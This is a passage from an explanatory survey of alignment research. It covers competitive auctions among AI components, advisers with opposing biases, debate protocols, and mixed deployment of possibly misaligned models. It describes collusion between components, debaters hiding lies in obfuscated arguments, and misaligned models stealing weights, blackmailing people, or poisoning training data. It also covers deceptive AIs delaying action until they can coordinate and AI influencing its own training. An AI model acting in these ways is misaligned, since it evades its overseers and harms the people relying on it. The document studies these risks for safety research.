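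When winners pay what they bid, each component has a reason to bid less than the right to act is worth to it. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the right to act is worth 5 to a component and the best rival bid is 3. Any bid above 3 wins at a price of 3, so bidding less than 5 saves nothing and risks losing. If the best rival bid is 6, the component can win only by paying 6, which is more than the right is worth to it. Bidding 5 is therefore the best strategy whatever the rivals do.

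The system does best by choosing the component with the highest optimal value, which is the expected total reward if that component acts now and the system chooses as well as possible from then on. If every component bids its optimal value, the highest bidder is always the right one to act. But a component's income depends on what later components will bid, so Chang and colleagues proved a weaker result than the one for a single auction. They showed that bidding the optimal value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no component can gain by changing its bids if the others keep theirs the same.

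The second-price rule also reopens Holland's loophole. If the previous owner receives the highest bid while the winner pays only the second-highest, the system has to create the difference. A component could then bid a very high amount without paying more, inflating every earlier price, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble. To fix this, they start with at least two copies of every component. Copies place the same value on the right to act, so in equilibrium the two highest bids are equal and the winner pays exactly what the previous owner receives.

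One simulated task was a corridor of six positions with a reward only at the far end. Without copies, bids either faded to almost nothing near the start or formed bubbles in which the component for moving the wrong way bid the most. The system learned fastest when it used copies and the second-highest bid went to the previous owner. In another task, the auction adapted to a changed goal faster than a single learner that chose among the same ready-made skills.

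The theorem establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but not that components will learn to reach it, and there are also bad equilibria. In an example from Chang and colleagues, two components value the right to act at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The worse component wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to displace it. With two copies of each component, bids of 100, 0, 0 and 0 are just as stable, although the copies put pressure on the overbidder during learning. In tasks of limited length, truthful bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

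The assumption that components do not collude is the most likely to fail. Suppose lifting the parcel is worth 10 to both copies of the lifting component, and 5 to a clumsier component that drops it half the time. Honest copies both bid 10, so the price is 10. If one copy agrees to bid 0, the price falls to 5 and the copies can share a profit of 5. The component that crossed the room now earns 5 instead of 10, so a component that leads the robot to a parcel worth only 7 can outbid it. Copying every component as a remedy for bubbles adds no variety, and it makes collusion easier by giving each component a partner with identical interests.

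Even without collusion, the auction selects for whatever the reward measures. If the robot earns 10 for any parcel, including other people's, truthful bidding leads it to steal their parcels.

### Markets that divide the world into goods

In all these auctions, the winner buys the whole state of the world, so it has to estimate the whole state's value. Real firms buy only the materials they need. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposed a "wide market" that splits the state into goods, such as the amount of iron ore. Components buy bundles of goods, change only what they own, and sell the results. Many can act at the same time, and a component that makes steel does not have to estimate the value of wheat.

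If prices are stable, a component can work out what to offer for its inputs from the price of its output. If one more unit of ore yields half a unit of steel, and steel sells for 8 per unit, that ore is worth 4 to the component. Repeating this calculation from the final consumers back to the raw materials applies the chain rule of calculus, which backpropagation also uses to work out how much each part of a neural network contributed to an error. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh derived this correspondence for a market in which the pattern of trade is already fixed.

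They also proved that, for any fully connected neural network of a common type, some market computes the same function. The market's state is the set of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and each component applies one layer's calculation. Only components whose parameters match the network's have wealth. This shows that a market can represent a trained network, but not that trading would find one, because they chose the right parameters by hand.

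The remaining claims are conjectures. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect wide markets to work much better than single-good auctions and to spend more computation on harder problems. They also expect these markets to allow "complete feedback", in which an overseer can correct any part of the system by adding a trader that profits if the correction helps. They acknowledge that the claim about complete feedback needs formal results, and they leave open when such markets converge. Their algorithm assumes a way to compute prices at which every good sells, but computing those prices is often intractable. It also chooses components by trial and error, whereas backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each parameter.

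### Advisers whose biases cancel

An auction decides which component acts. Often, though, a person acts, and the components can influence her only through what they tell her. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several advisers, each trying to influence her actions for its own benefit. In the main example, a doctor asks several AI systems about treatments, and each system slightly favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. No adviser is aligned with the doctor, but each drug has only one manufacturer, so averaging the advisers' goals cancels their biases.

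The general condition is that the user's goals lie close to some weighted average of the advisers' goals. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility, which measures how good action $a$ is for her when the state of the world is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be the utility of adviser $i$. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. There must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and state

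$$\left|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

These weights describe the advisers' goals and are not influence weights. The user does not need to know them.

Suppose a treatment has two aims, fast recovery and low cost, each scored from 0 to 1, and the user weights them 0.5 and 0.5. One adviser weights them 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 0.9. The equal average of the advisers' goals matches the user's, so $\varepsilon$ is 0. If the second adviser instead weights the aims 0.8 and 0.2, every weighted average of the two advisers' goals puts at least 0.8 on recovery. The average closest to the user's goals is then 0.8 and 0.2, which can differ from her utility by up to 0.3.

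Collina and colleagues proved that, in every Nash equilibrium among the advisers, the user's expected utility is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what she would get from a perfectly aligned adviser. She loses nothing if there are advisers on both sides of her, but if both are on the same side, the bound allows a loss of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also permits weights that sum to less than one, which reduces the possible loss to 0.375, but this is still large. Adding advisers therefore helps only if they differ from the user in different directions.

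To prove this, suppose one adviser switched to answering exactly as a perfectly aligned adviser would. The user would learn her best action, and the result would be the same whichever adviser switched. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities would not rise. That average matches the user's own utility to within $\varepsilon$, so a perfectly aligned adviser would raise her utility by at most $2\varepsilon$ over what she already gets in equilibrium.

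Consulting people with opposite biases is not enough by itself. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor wants convictions and a defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge already leans towards conviction. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. The judge's expected utility is then 5/3, the same as from convicting everybody without any advice, whereas always being right would give 2. A prosecutor who takes the defence lawyer's tactics into account can double their own expected utility, from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing the truth.

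Another version of the theorem covers a user who tests all the advisers and then deals only with the best one. The same bound of $2\varepsilon$ holds, even if a perfectly aligned adviser could not have taught her everything. The chosen adviser has all the influence, so the effective number of advisers is 1, but the rivals that could replace it still protect the user. If a company bought up or shut down those rivals, the guarantee would no longer hold.

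The theorems assume that all the advisers have the same information. If only one adviser knows about a dangerous side effect, no rival can offer to reveal it. The theorems also assume that the advisers act separately. Suppose a user gives recovery a weight of 0.7 and low cost a weight of 0.3. One adviser uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, another uses 0.1 and 0.9, and the two form a cartel that maximises the sum of their utilities. The cartel acts like a single adviser that weights recovery and low cost equally. It would prefer a treatment that scores 0.5 on recovery and 0.7 on low cost to one that scores 0.8 and 0.3, although the user values the first at 0.56 and the second at 0.65.

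### How often the condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of language models' answers come closer to a target than any single model does. In one test, they asked a model to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then asked it again with 100 rewordings of the instructions. Measured against the original ratings, the best weighted combination of the reworded versions had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. The reduction was about 71% in a second test, where the target was people's average ratings of films. A plain average did worse than the best single version on the films, so the improvement there depended on the weights.

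A third test used real survey answers on topics such as gender, race and climate, with nine language models as the advisers and individual respondents as the users. Combinations of models again matched respondents better than any single model did, and the match generally improved as the number of models grew.

These results support the idea that a group can surround a target that none of its members matches. They are weaker evidence for the theorem's condition, because they measure average error, while the theorem requires a bound for every action and state. The ethics test is also artificial, because the target and the advisers were the same model with slightly different instructions.

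Collina and colleagues also calculated how many advisers are enough if each adviser's goals are a noisy but unbiased copy of the user's, with independent errors. With ten actions and ten states, about 415 advisers guarantee an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 with 95% probability. This guarantee would not hold if the errors were correlated, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the advisers share.

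In small simulated games with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem's bound, and sometimes did no better. Adding a second adviser usually improved the user's result significantly.

### Personalised and anonymous advice

Real advisers serve many users with different goals. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared providers that can tailor a model to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same model. The condition on goals now requires that each provider's utility be roughly a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility be close to a weighted combination of the providers' terms for that user.

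With personalised models, the earlier guarantee holds for every user, because if one user is getting poor advice, some provider can gain by offering better advice to her alone. The benchmark is a perfectly aligned adviser that knows only what all the relevant providers know.

With anonymous models, the same condition can leave users with no useful advice. Suppose there are two providers and two users with identical tastes. The first provider gains 1/3 if user 1 acts correctly and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing, and the second provider's gains are the same with the users swapped. If both providers stay silent, the users do nothing and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that told the truth would inform both users and get only 1/3. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, even though both users would benefit from the truth.

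Anonymous advice is safe under stricter conditions. Each provider's own utility must be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and providers must be able to reveal everything they know. Even then, adding one user whose inaction benefits a provider can lead that provider to withhold information from everyone. With personalised models, adding a user does not affect the other users' guarantees.

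In tests on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the stricter condition had fitting errors 30 to 40% larger. Relying on a single provider was especially risky, because many models gave almost no weight to at least one group. Adding one or two providers improved coverage of the worst-served group by orders of magnitude. The benefit of personalisation also depends on competition, because a monopolist that can send private messages to each user can exploit each one separately.

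### Why debate can extend a judge's reach

The user in these models understands what her advisers tell her, but a real user with a hard scientific or technical question may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems by having them take turns making short statements and rewarding only the one that the human judge favours. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

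Their mathematical argument replaces the human with a fast algorithm $H$ that judges statements. "Fast" means that its number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer only the questions in the class P, those that a fast algorithm can solve. If one AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can handle the class NP, whose answers are easy to check but may be hard to find. In a debate with two statements, Alice argues for yes and Bob replies, and the right answer is yes if

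$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

This means that Alice has some statement $x$ that convinces the judge about question $q$ whatever reply $y$ Bob gives. Each extra statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially many steps.

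Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to split her count, so she says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half, where there are only two. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that 15 is 3 times 5. Thirty splits are enough for a range of a billion numbers.

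*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) strengthened this result by proving that the number of places in the debate the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

A debate keeps two components influential during training, but not necessarily afterwards. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained system can give its answer without holding the debate. The two debaters may also be copies of one model, with the same knowledge but opposing rewards.

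### Lies that are too long to refute

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime game, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. For numbers of 200 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{100}$ steps, far more than any computer can perform. If Bob can only guess, he has to pick the false half at every split to expose a single well-hidden lie. His chance of doing so is 1 in 16 in the small game and about one in a billion in a game with 30 splits.

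Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise warns against taking the theorem to mean that people could supervise systems that powerful, and argues that theories of oversight should focus on what the systems can learn.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a form of this problem that affects ordinary arguments, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. This can happen even when the debaters are equally skilled, because building such an argument can take far less work than finding its flaw.

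Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed an answer in 2024, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates. The task must be written as a step-by-step computation that sometimes requires a human judgement. One debater reports the probability of each result in the computation. If the opponent disputes a report, the debate stops and the judge checks only that report, using a few human judgements if necessary. If the opponent never objects, the first debater wins. An honest opponent can find a false step by running the same computation, and the work is feasible for both debaters. However, the method covers only problems for which an honest debater can carry out the whole computation.

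Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, covers more problems. It requires that the claim can be split into parts so that small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole claim. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the opponent's winning strategy may depend on how the dishonest debater plays.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed both limitations for the same class of problems. In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. When Bob checks a random paper from her two thirds, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. After sixteen such checks, the chance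 that he has missed every lie is at most about 1%.

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false report could change the outcome, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. Otherwise, Bob chooses a part at random and Alice breaks it down in the same way. This repeats until the parts are simple enough for a person to judge.

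Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers. After $d$ levels, one run of the debate exposes a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. If $\rho$ is 4 and each part is split into 99 at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 final parts, but about 300 runs are enough to expose a lie with 99% probability. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use people's judgements but not any pattern in how they make them.

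This answers Barnes's objection by excluding some arguments. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps that must all be right, an error in any one of them overturns it, so $\rho$ is 1,000. Excluding such chains stops a dishonest debater from winning with one, but it also stops an honest debater who has no other argument.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All these protocols treat the human's final judgements as correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) dropped that assumption for a person who questions a single AI adviser. The person accepts a claim after it has passed enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Extra checks catch more false claims, but each also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

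Suppose a person accepts a claim only if it passes all seven checks. A false claim passes each check with probability 0.5, including when the person makes a mistake, and a true claim passes each with probability 0.98. The person then accepts fewer than 1% of false claims and about 87% of true ones. If tiredness lowers the pass rate for true claims to 0.9, the person accepts only 48% of them. Zhang and colleagues found that splitting a review into small checks can still work better than one large check for the same total effort, if each small check is sufficiently easier to carry out.

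Predictable mistakes are more dangerous in a debate than random ones, because the debaters choose what the judge sees. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 128, and the judge can correctly tell whether 127 of the 128 numbers are prime but believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. The correct count is 31. Alice can win by claiming 32, because she can place her one lie so that every challenge leads to 91. If she honestly claims 31, a dishonest Bob can win by steering the debate to 91.

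## Arguments about trusting one agent or a mixture

Suppose a company has five AI models and cannot tell which are misaligned. It can run many copies of the model it trusts most, or divide the work among all five. The online essay *The Case for Mixed Deployment* argues for dividing the work. Copies of one model have the same goals, so they are either all aligned or all misaligned. A group of different models is more likely to contain at least one aligned model, but less likely to contain only aligned ones.

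### Five models with a 20% risk each

Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. Five copies of one model are all aligned with probability 0.8. Five independent models are all aligned with probability $0.8^5\approx 0.33$, and at least one is aligned with probability $1-0.2^5\approx 0.9997$. In both cases, a fifth of the work goes to misaligned models on average.

If the five models are always either all aligned or all misaligned, a mixture has the same chance of disaster as copies of one model. If they are partly correlated, the chance is between that of copies and that of independent models. The table shows how the chance of disaster depends on how many misaligned models it takes to cause one. The last column assumes that the five models are perfectly correlated half the time and independent otherwise.

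| Misaligned models needed | Copies of one model | Five independent models | Five partly correlated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 67% | 44% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 23% |
| 3 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.03% | 10% |

A mixture is more dangerous than copies of one model if one or two bad models are enough to cause harm, and safer if it takes three or more. Correlation between the models moves every figure towards 20%, which weakens the arguments both for and against a mixture.

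According to the essay, the same choice depends on how danger grows with the share of misaligned models. If most of the danger arises only when that share is very high, a mixture is safer. The company should use only its most trusted model if even a small share brings most of the danger, or if danger is proportional to the share, because then only the average risk matters.

The essay's main example has one trusted type of model and nine suspicious types. There is a 20% chance that all ten types are misaligned and a 20% chance that none are. In the remaining 60% of cases, each type is misaligned independently, with probability 10% for the trusted type and 20% for each suspicious type. The chance of disaster is the misaligned share of the deployment raised to the fifth power, so it is 3% when half the deployment is misaligned.

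Using the trusted type alone gives a 26% risk of disaster. The best mixture, which assigns that type about 19% of the work, lowers the risk to about 20%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the case in which every type is misaligned, where no mixture can help. But if a single misaligned type were enough for disaster, the risk would still be 26% with the trusted type alone and about 73% with a mixture of all ten.

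### When one member is enough

One aligned model can be enough for safety if it can give the overseer something to check. Suppose a misaligned model has written a program with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Finding the trigger may be very hard, but once an aligned model names it, the overseer can test it by running the program. An aligned model can also do its best on tests of ability, which shows what abilities the other models may be concealing, or reveal the signals that misaligned models use to coordinate. Even if two models accuse each other and neither can prove its case, the overseer has evidence that something is wrong.

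One misaligned model can cause a disaster if it can do enough harm alone before anyone stops it. It might copy itself to an outside server, leak private data, blackmail someone or corrupt the data that will train later models. Research may be especially fragile, and the essay suggests that corrupting 5% of the work would ruin the result of some projects.

The essay concludes that one good member is more likely to ensure safety than one bad member is to cause catastrophe. This judgement depends on what the models are allowed to do. If they only advise or check, a bad member has to get past the overseer, and a good one can give a warning. If each can act alone, a warning may come after the damage is done. The judgement also assumes that the overseer can recognise a valid warning, which Barnes's work on obfuscated arguments gives reason to doubt.

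A commenter on the essay proposed a stricter comparison. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every model is misaligned, and that misaligned models monitoring one another would steal their own weights 30% of the time. The risk of theft is then 15%, and a deployment in which aligned and misaligned models each take half the actions is better only if its risk is lower than that. The commenter expected little benefit from giving the misaligned model half as many opportunities. They thought monitoring by an aligned model would help more, but were unsure whether it would halve the risk.

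The essay's calculations leave out one possible advantage of mixtures. Misaligned models from different sources may have different goals and expose each other's plans. Another commenter suggested that the models might instead all be biased in the same direction and collude.

### Whether all models share the same fate

Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that advanced AI systems will probably be so alike that either all are aligned or all are misaligned. (A takeoff is a period in which AI becomes far more capable.) If he is right, companies will not be able to build the independent mixture in the table.

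In the discussion below the post, Hubinger argued that the alignment of the first advanced system would largely determine the alignment of later ones. He reasoned that once a system is general enough to do every task, adapting it to one job only specifies which task to do. It does not change whether the system tries to do the tasks it receives or pursues some other goal. He added that organisations tend to copy one another, even when a method has known safety problems.

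Hubinger also expected less warning if AI systems are similar to one another. A deceptive AI might act too early, giving people warning, if it expected to be replaced by an AI with different goals. If any replacement would share its goals, it could wait until all the systems were able to act together.

A critic replied that systems may use similar algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for a particular use. If alignment depends on fine-tuning, it could vary from one use to another. The critic still expected most systems to be similarly aligned, because people would work to align all of them. The critic also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily, since humans are similar too and fail to reach agreements all the time. Even identical copies can conflict if each wants resources for itself.

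The critic argued that there could be warnings, because some deceptive systems will hide their deception badly and others may deceive people for smaller prizes, such as a company's money. Hubinger answered that developers would catch the clumsy ones in training and not release them. The critic thought catching one would itself be a warning, because it could persuade experts that the danger is real.

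The critic's doubts about cooperation matter for mixtures because misaligned systems may have different goals. In Collina and colleagues' theorem, a user can do well without any aligned adviser, as long as the advisers' biases lie in different directions. A mixture could therefore be useful even if Hubinger is right that every member is misaligned. But Hubinger expected misaligned systems to have similar goals, and if they do, the benefit would disappear. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, but shared mistakes are only indirect evidence of shared goals.

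### An ecosystem of partly aligned agents

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. They argue that people should instead maintain an ecosystem of agents with different, partly overlapping goals, so that the agents keep one another in check. They call this variety "agentic neurodivergence".

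*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether the agent will settle on a stable answer. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An agent could run a program in the background and keep changing its answer until the program stops. This agent would settle exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given agent will settle would also solve Turing's problem.

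This proves that no single test works for every possible agent, but not that every powerful agent is misaligned or that nobody can verify a particular one. An agent that always answers "no" settles, for example, and designers can use only agents whose behaviour they can analyse. An agent can also settle on a harmful answer, so settling is not the same as being aligned.

The proof gives no special support to ecosystems either. A group of interacting agents is itself a program, so no general test can determine, for every such group, whether it will settle. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that, by the same proof, no one can guarantee steering an AI's behaviour. They also state that the probability of every agent becoming harmful falls exponentially with the number of agents. This is the same calculation as $0.2^5$, and it requires the agents to be independent. A low probability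 that all the agents become harmful also gives no protection where a single harmful agent is enough to cause the damage.

Their experiment consisted of ten debates on ethical questions, such as whether to guarantee everyone a basic income. In one setting, commercial models such as ChatGPT and Grok debated with a human expert who tried to provoke them. In the other, openly available models debated with two models instructed to be subversive. Each debate had at most 50 comments, and the researchers analysed 1,029 comments in all.

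Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues grouped comments by meaning and tracked how each model's position changed. The open models produced more than 12 clusters of opinion, compared with a peak of five for the commercial ones, and changed position far more often. The researchers interpret this variety as a source of resilience.

The comparison cannot show that openness caused the difference, because the two settings used different models, and one had a human provocateur while the other had two AI provocateurs. An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), acknowledges that the second provocateur probably explains some of the extra variability. The measure of opinion change is also loose, because it gives a weight of 40% to a comment's meaning, 30% to its complexity and 30% to its emotional tone, so a shift in tone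 can add to the measured change in opinion.

The experiment measured how varied and how easily influenced the models were, but not how much harm they did or prevented. The subversive models influenced the others, and two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with them. This is a reason to worry about capture, because a hostile agent may be able to corrupt a model as easily as a helpful agent can correct it.

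King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports that the commercial models' rigidity also made them harder to correct if they were already misaligned. This is plausible, but the commercial models in the debates mostly defended human interests from the start, so testing the claim would require starting with a misaligned commercial model and trying to correct it.

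### Sub-agents that bargain inside one agent

A single agent may also contain a mixture. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo proposes treating an agent's goals as sub-agents that protect their own interests and bargain with one another. The agent's higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic has to bargain with the rest. Outside incentives affect each sub-agent's bargaining position but don't dictate the result.

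On this view, an agent can become more intelligent without ending up with one simple goal. A crude early goal can keep its influence through an agreement made before the other goals grew stronger. Ngo compares this to the way childhood goals still affect an adult's behaviour. Respecting old agreements may also become easier as the agent gains capabilities and resources.

Ngo discusses several objections. Sub-agents may not be aware enough of their situation to bargain. Training may also change a neural network's goals whether or not the sub-agents consent, though a capable AI might influence its own training by choosing the data or persuading its developers. And nobody outside the agent enforces its internal agreements. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises should expect its future self to break the promises it makes now, so both gain from a habit of keeping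 them. Whether this reasoning holds is an open question.

If sub-agents bargain, an aligned one might gain influence because it could warn humans about the others, even if it never did. This resembles the argument that one aligned model can protect a mixture, but it is more speculative because an overseer can question a separate model directly and may have no way to question a sub-agent.

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives the main reason to expect a coalition to collapse into a single agent. Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Efficient bargaining under these conditions leads to one utility function with fixed weights.

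Suppose one sub-agent wants to work on medicine and another on music, and the agent divides 100 hours between them to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. If each utility equals the hours received, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give all 100 hours to medicine, while equal weights make the agent indifferent between every possible division. If each utility is the square root of the hours, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 69 hours to medicine and 31 to music. A single utility function can therefore preserve several goals. But once the utilities are combined, neither sub-agent can veto a decision or reopen the agreement.

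When the weights are equal and utility equals hours, both sub-agents might prefer a coin toss to giving all the time to one of them. An expected-utility maximiser cannot prefer the toss, because it values a toss at the average of the two outcomes, which is never higher than the better one. The independence axiom rules out this preference, and Ngo follows Scott Garrabrant in rejecting the axiom, partly because bargainers may care about fairness. But whoever loses the toss will want another, so the agreement lasts only if the sub-agents keep their promises. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members' utilities are known, while real bargainers may exaggerate theirs to get a better deal.

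The theorem does not cover sub-agents with different beliefs, but such differences may be even worse for variety. Suppose two sub-agents disagree about whether it will rain. Each expects to gain from an agreement that gives more influence to whichever one forecasts better. In his work on negotiable reinforcement learning, Andrew Critch found that efficient agreements take this form and change the weights by Bayes' rule, so the most accurate sub-agent eventually gets nearly all the influence. To stay plural, a coalition has to limit such agreements, even though every member expects to gain from them.

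### When pooling benefits every member

A coalition is more likely to last if every member gains from joining it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) work out when every member can gain. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and assume that it prefers the outcomes to which it gives high probability. Agent $i$'s welfare from outcome $o$ is $\ln P_i(o)$, a measure they chose because language models are trained to maximise the log probability of text.

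They compare two ways of combining agents with weights $\beta_i$ that sum to one:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i\beta_iP_i(o),\qquad P_{\text{log}}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_iP_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The linear pool is a weighted average. The logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, and $Z$ rescales the products so that they sum to one. An outcome therefore gets a low probability if any member with a large weight gives it a very low one. Many neural networks do the equivalent of logarithmic pooling when they add scores from several parts before converting the totals into probabilities.

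An agent benefits if its expected welfare under the pooled distribution is higher than under its own:

$$\Delta_i=\sum_oP(o)\ln P_i(o)-\sum_oP_i(o)\ln P_i(o)>0$$

Suppose a chatbot has two equally weighted sub-agents. Both strongly favour answering a question carefully, but one would rather refuse than guess, and the other has the opposite preference.

| Distribution | Answer | Refuse | Guess | Expected welfare |
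|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent A alone | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | −0.375 for A |
| Sub-agent B alone | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.375 for B |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.417 for each |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 for each |

Both agents lose under the linear pool because it puts more probability on the outcome each likes least. They gain under the logarithmic pool, where each suppresses the other's second choice and some of the freed probability goes to the outcome they both prefer.

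Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. This follows from adding up the members' gains:

$$\sum_i\beta_i\Delta_i=-\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_j\,D(P_j,P_i)$$

Here $D$ is relative entropy, extended to any number of outcomes. It is positive whenever two distributions differ, so the weighted sum of the gains is negative unless all the members with positive weight are identical. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random, since each member decides with a probability equal to its weight.

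With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling also fails. Suppose A gives "yes" a lower probability than B does. The pooled probability of "yes" lies between the two. A gains only if its own probability of "yes" is above one half, and B gains only if its own is below one half. These conditions cannot both hold, because B gives "yes" the higher probability.

Lee and colleagues proved that, with three or more outcomes, there are groups of every size in which every member gains from logarithmic pooling, but also groups for which no positive weights achieve this. Suppose one agent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each agent gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 0.8, but every logarithmic pool with positive weights gives both favourites less than that. These agents lack the shared favourite that made agreement possible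 in the chatbot example.

Under logarithmic pooling, a member also cannot gain influence by splitting into copies that divide its old weight among them, because the pool does not change. Under Bayesian averaging, by contrast, Yao and colleagues found that extra copies of a model could attract extra weight. However, Lee and colleagues constructed cases in which an agent benefits from joining a group but one of its sub-agents loses, so an agreement that is stable at one level may be unstable at the level below.

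The definition of benefit is narrow. In the chatbot example, both sub-agents gain because the pool is more certain of their shared favourite. This makes sense if the probabilities represent preferences, but if they are honest forecasts, the calculation counts overconfidence as a benefit.

The theorems also do not model bargaining. The logarithmic pool adds the members' log-probability utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and converts the total into probabilities. Ngo's bargaining sub-agents were supposed to do more, such as insisting on fairness or holding others to past promises. The theorems show whether a given compromise would benefit everyone, but not whether sub-agents would reach it or keep to it.

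Lee and colleagues apply the framework to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to be helpful can make a hostile persona easier to bring out. They prove that if a helpful component gains weight while the pooled behaviour stays almost the same, either components that oppose it must gain weight or components that agree with it must lose weight to offset the change. This need not happen when training for helpfulness, which is meant to change behaviour, because a large enough change removes the need for an offset. Lee and colleagues caution that the components in their theory need not correspond to any persona or circuit that researchers could identify in a real model.

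## Training experiments: which systems lose variety and what preserves it

In theory, a small advantage can compound until one component has nearly all the influence, and this has happened in training experiments with two common kinds of AI system. The router in a mixture of experts may send almost all inputs to a few experts, and a language model trained with rewards may settle on one correct way of answering and stop using the others. Engineers have tried many remedies for both problems, and some raise accuracy as well as variety.

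### Why a router abandons experts

For each token, the router scores every expert and converts the scores into probabilities. It sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities, and only those experts learn from it. An expert that gets a few more tokens at the start therefore improves faster, and training then teaches the router to send it even more. Without a countermeasure, routers usually end up using only a small subset of their experts, a result called routing collapse (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026, *Slicing and Dicing*).

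Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced this feedback to two experts. Whenever the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises in proportion to a feedback strength $a$. All scores also decay at a rate $\gamma$. A temperature $T$ sets how much a difference in scores matters, with a lower temperature making the router more decisive. If $y$ is the difference between the two scores, then on average

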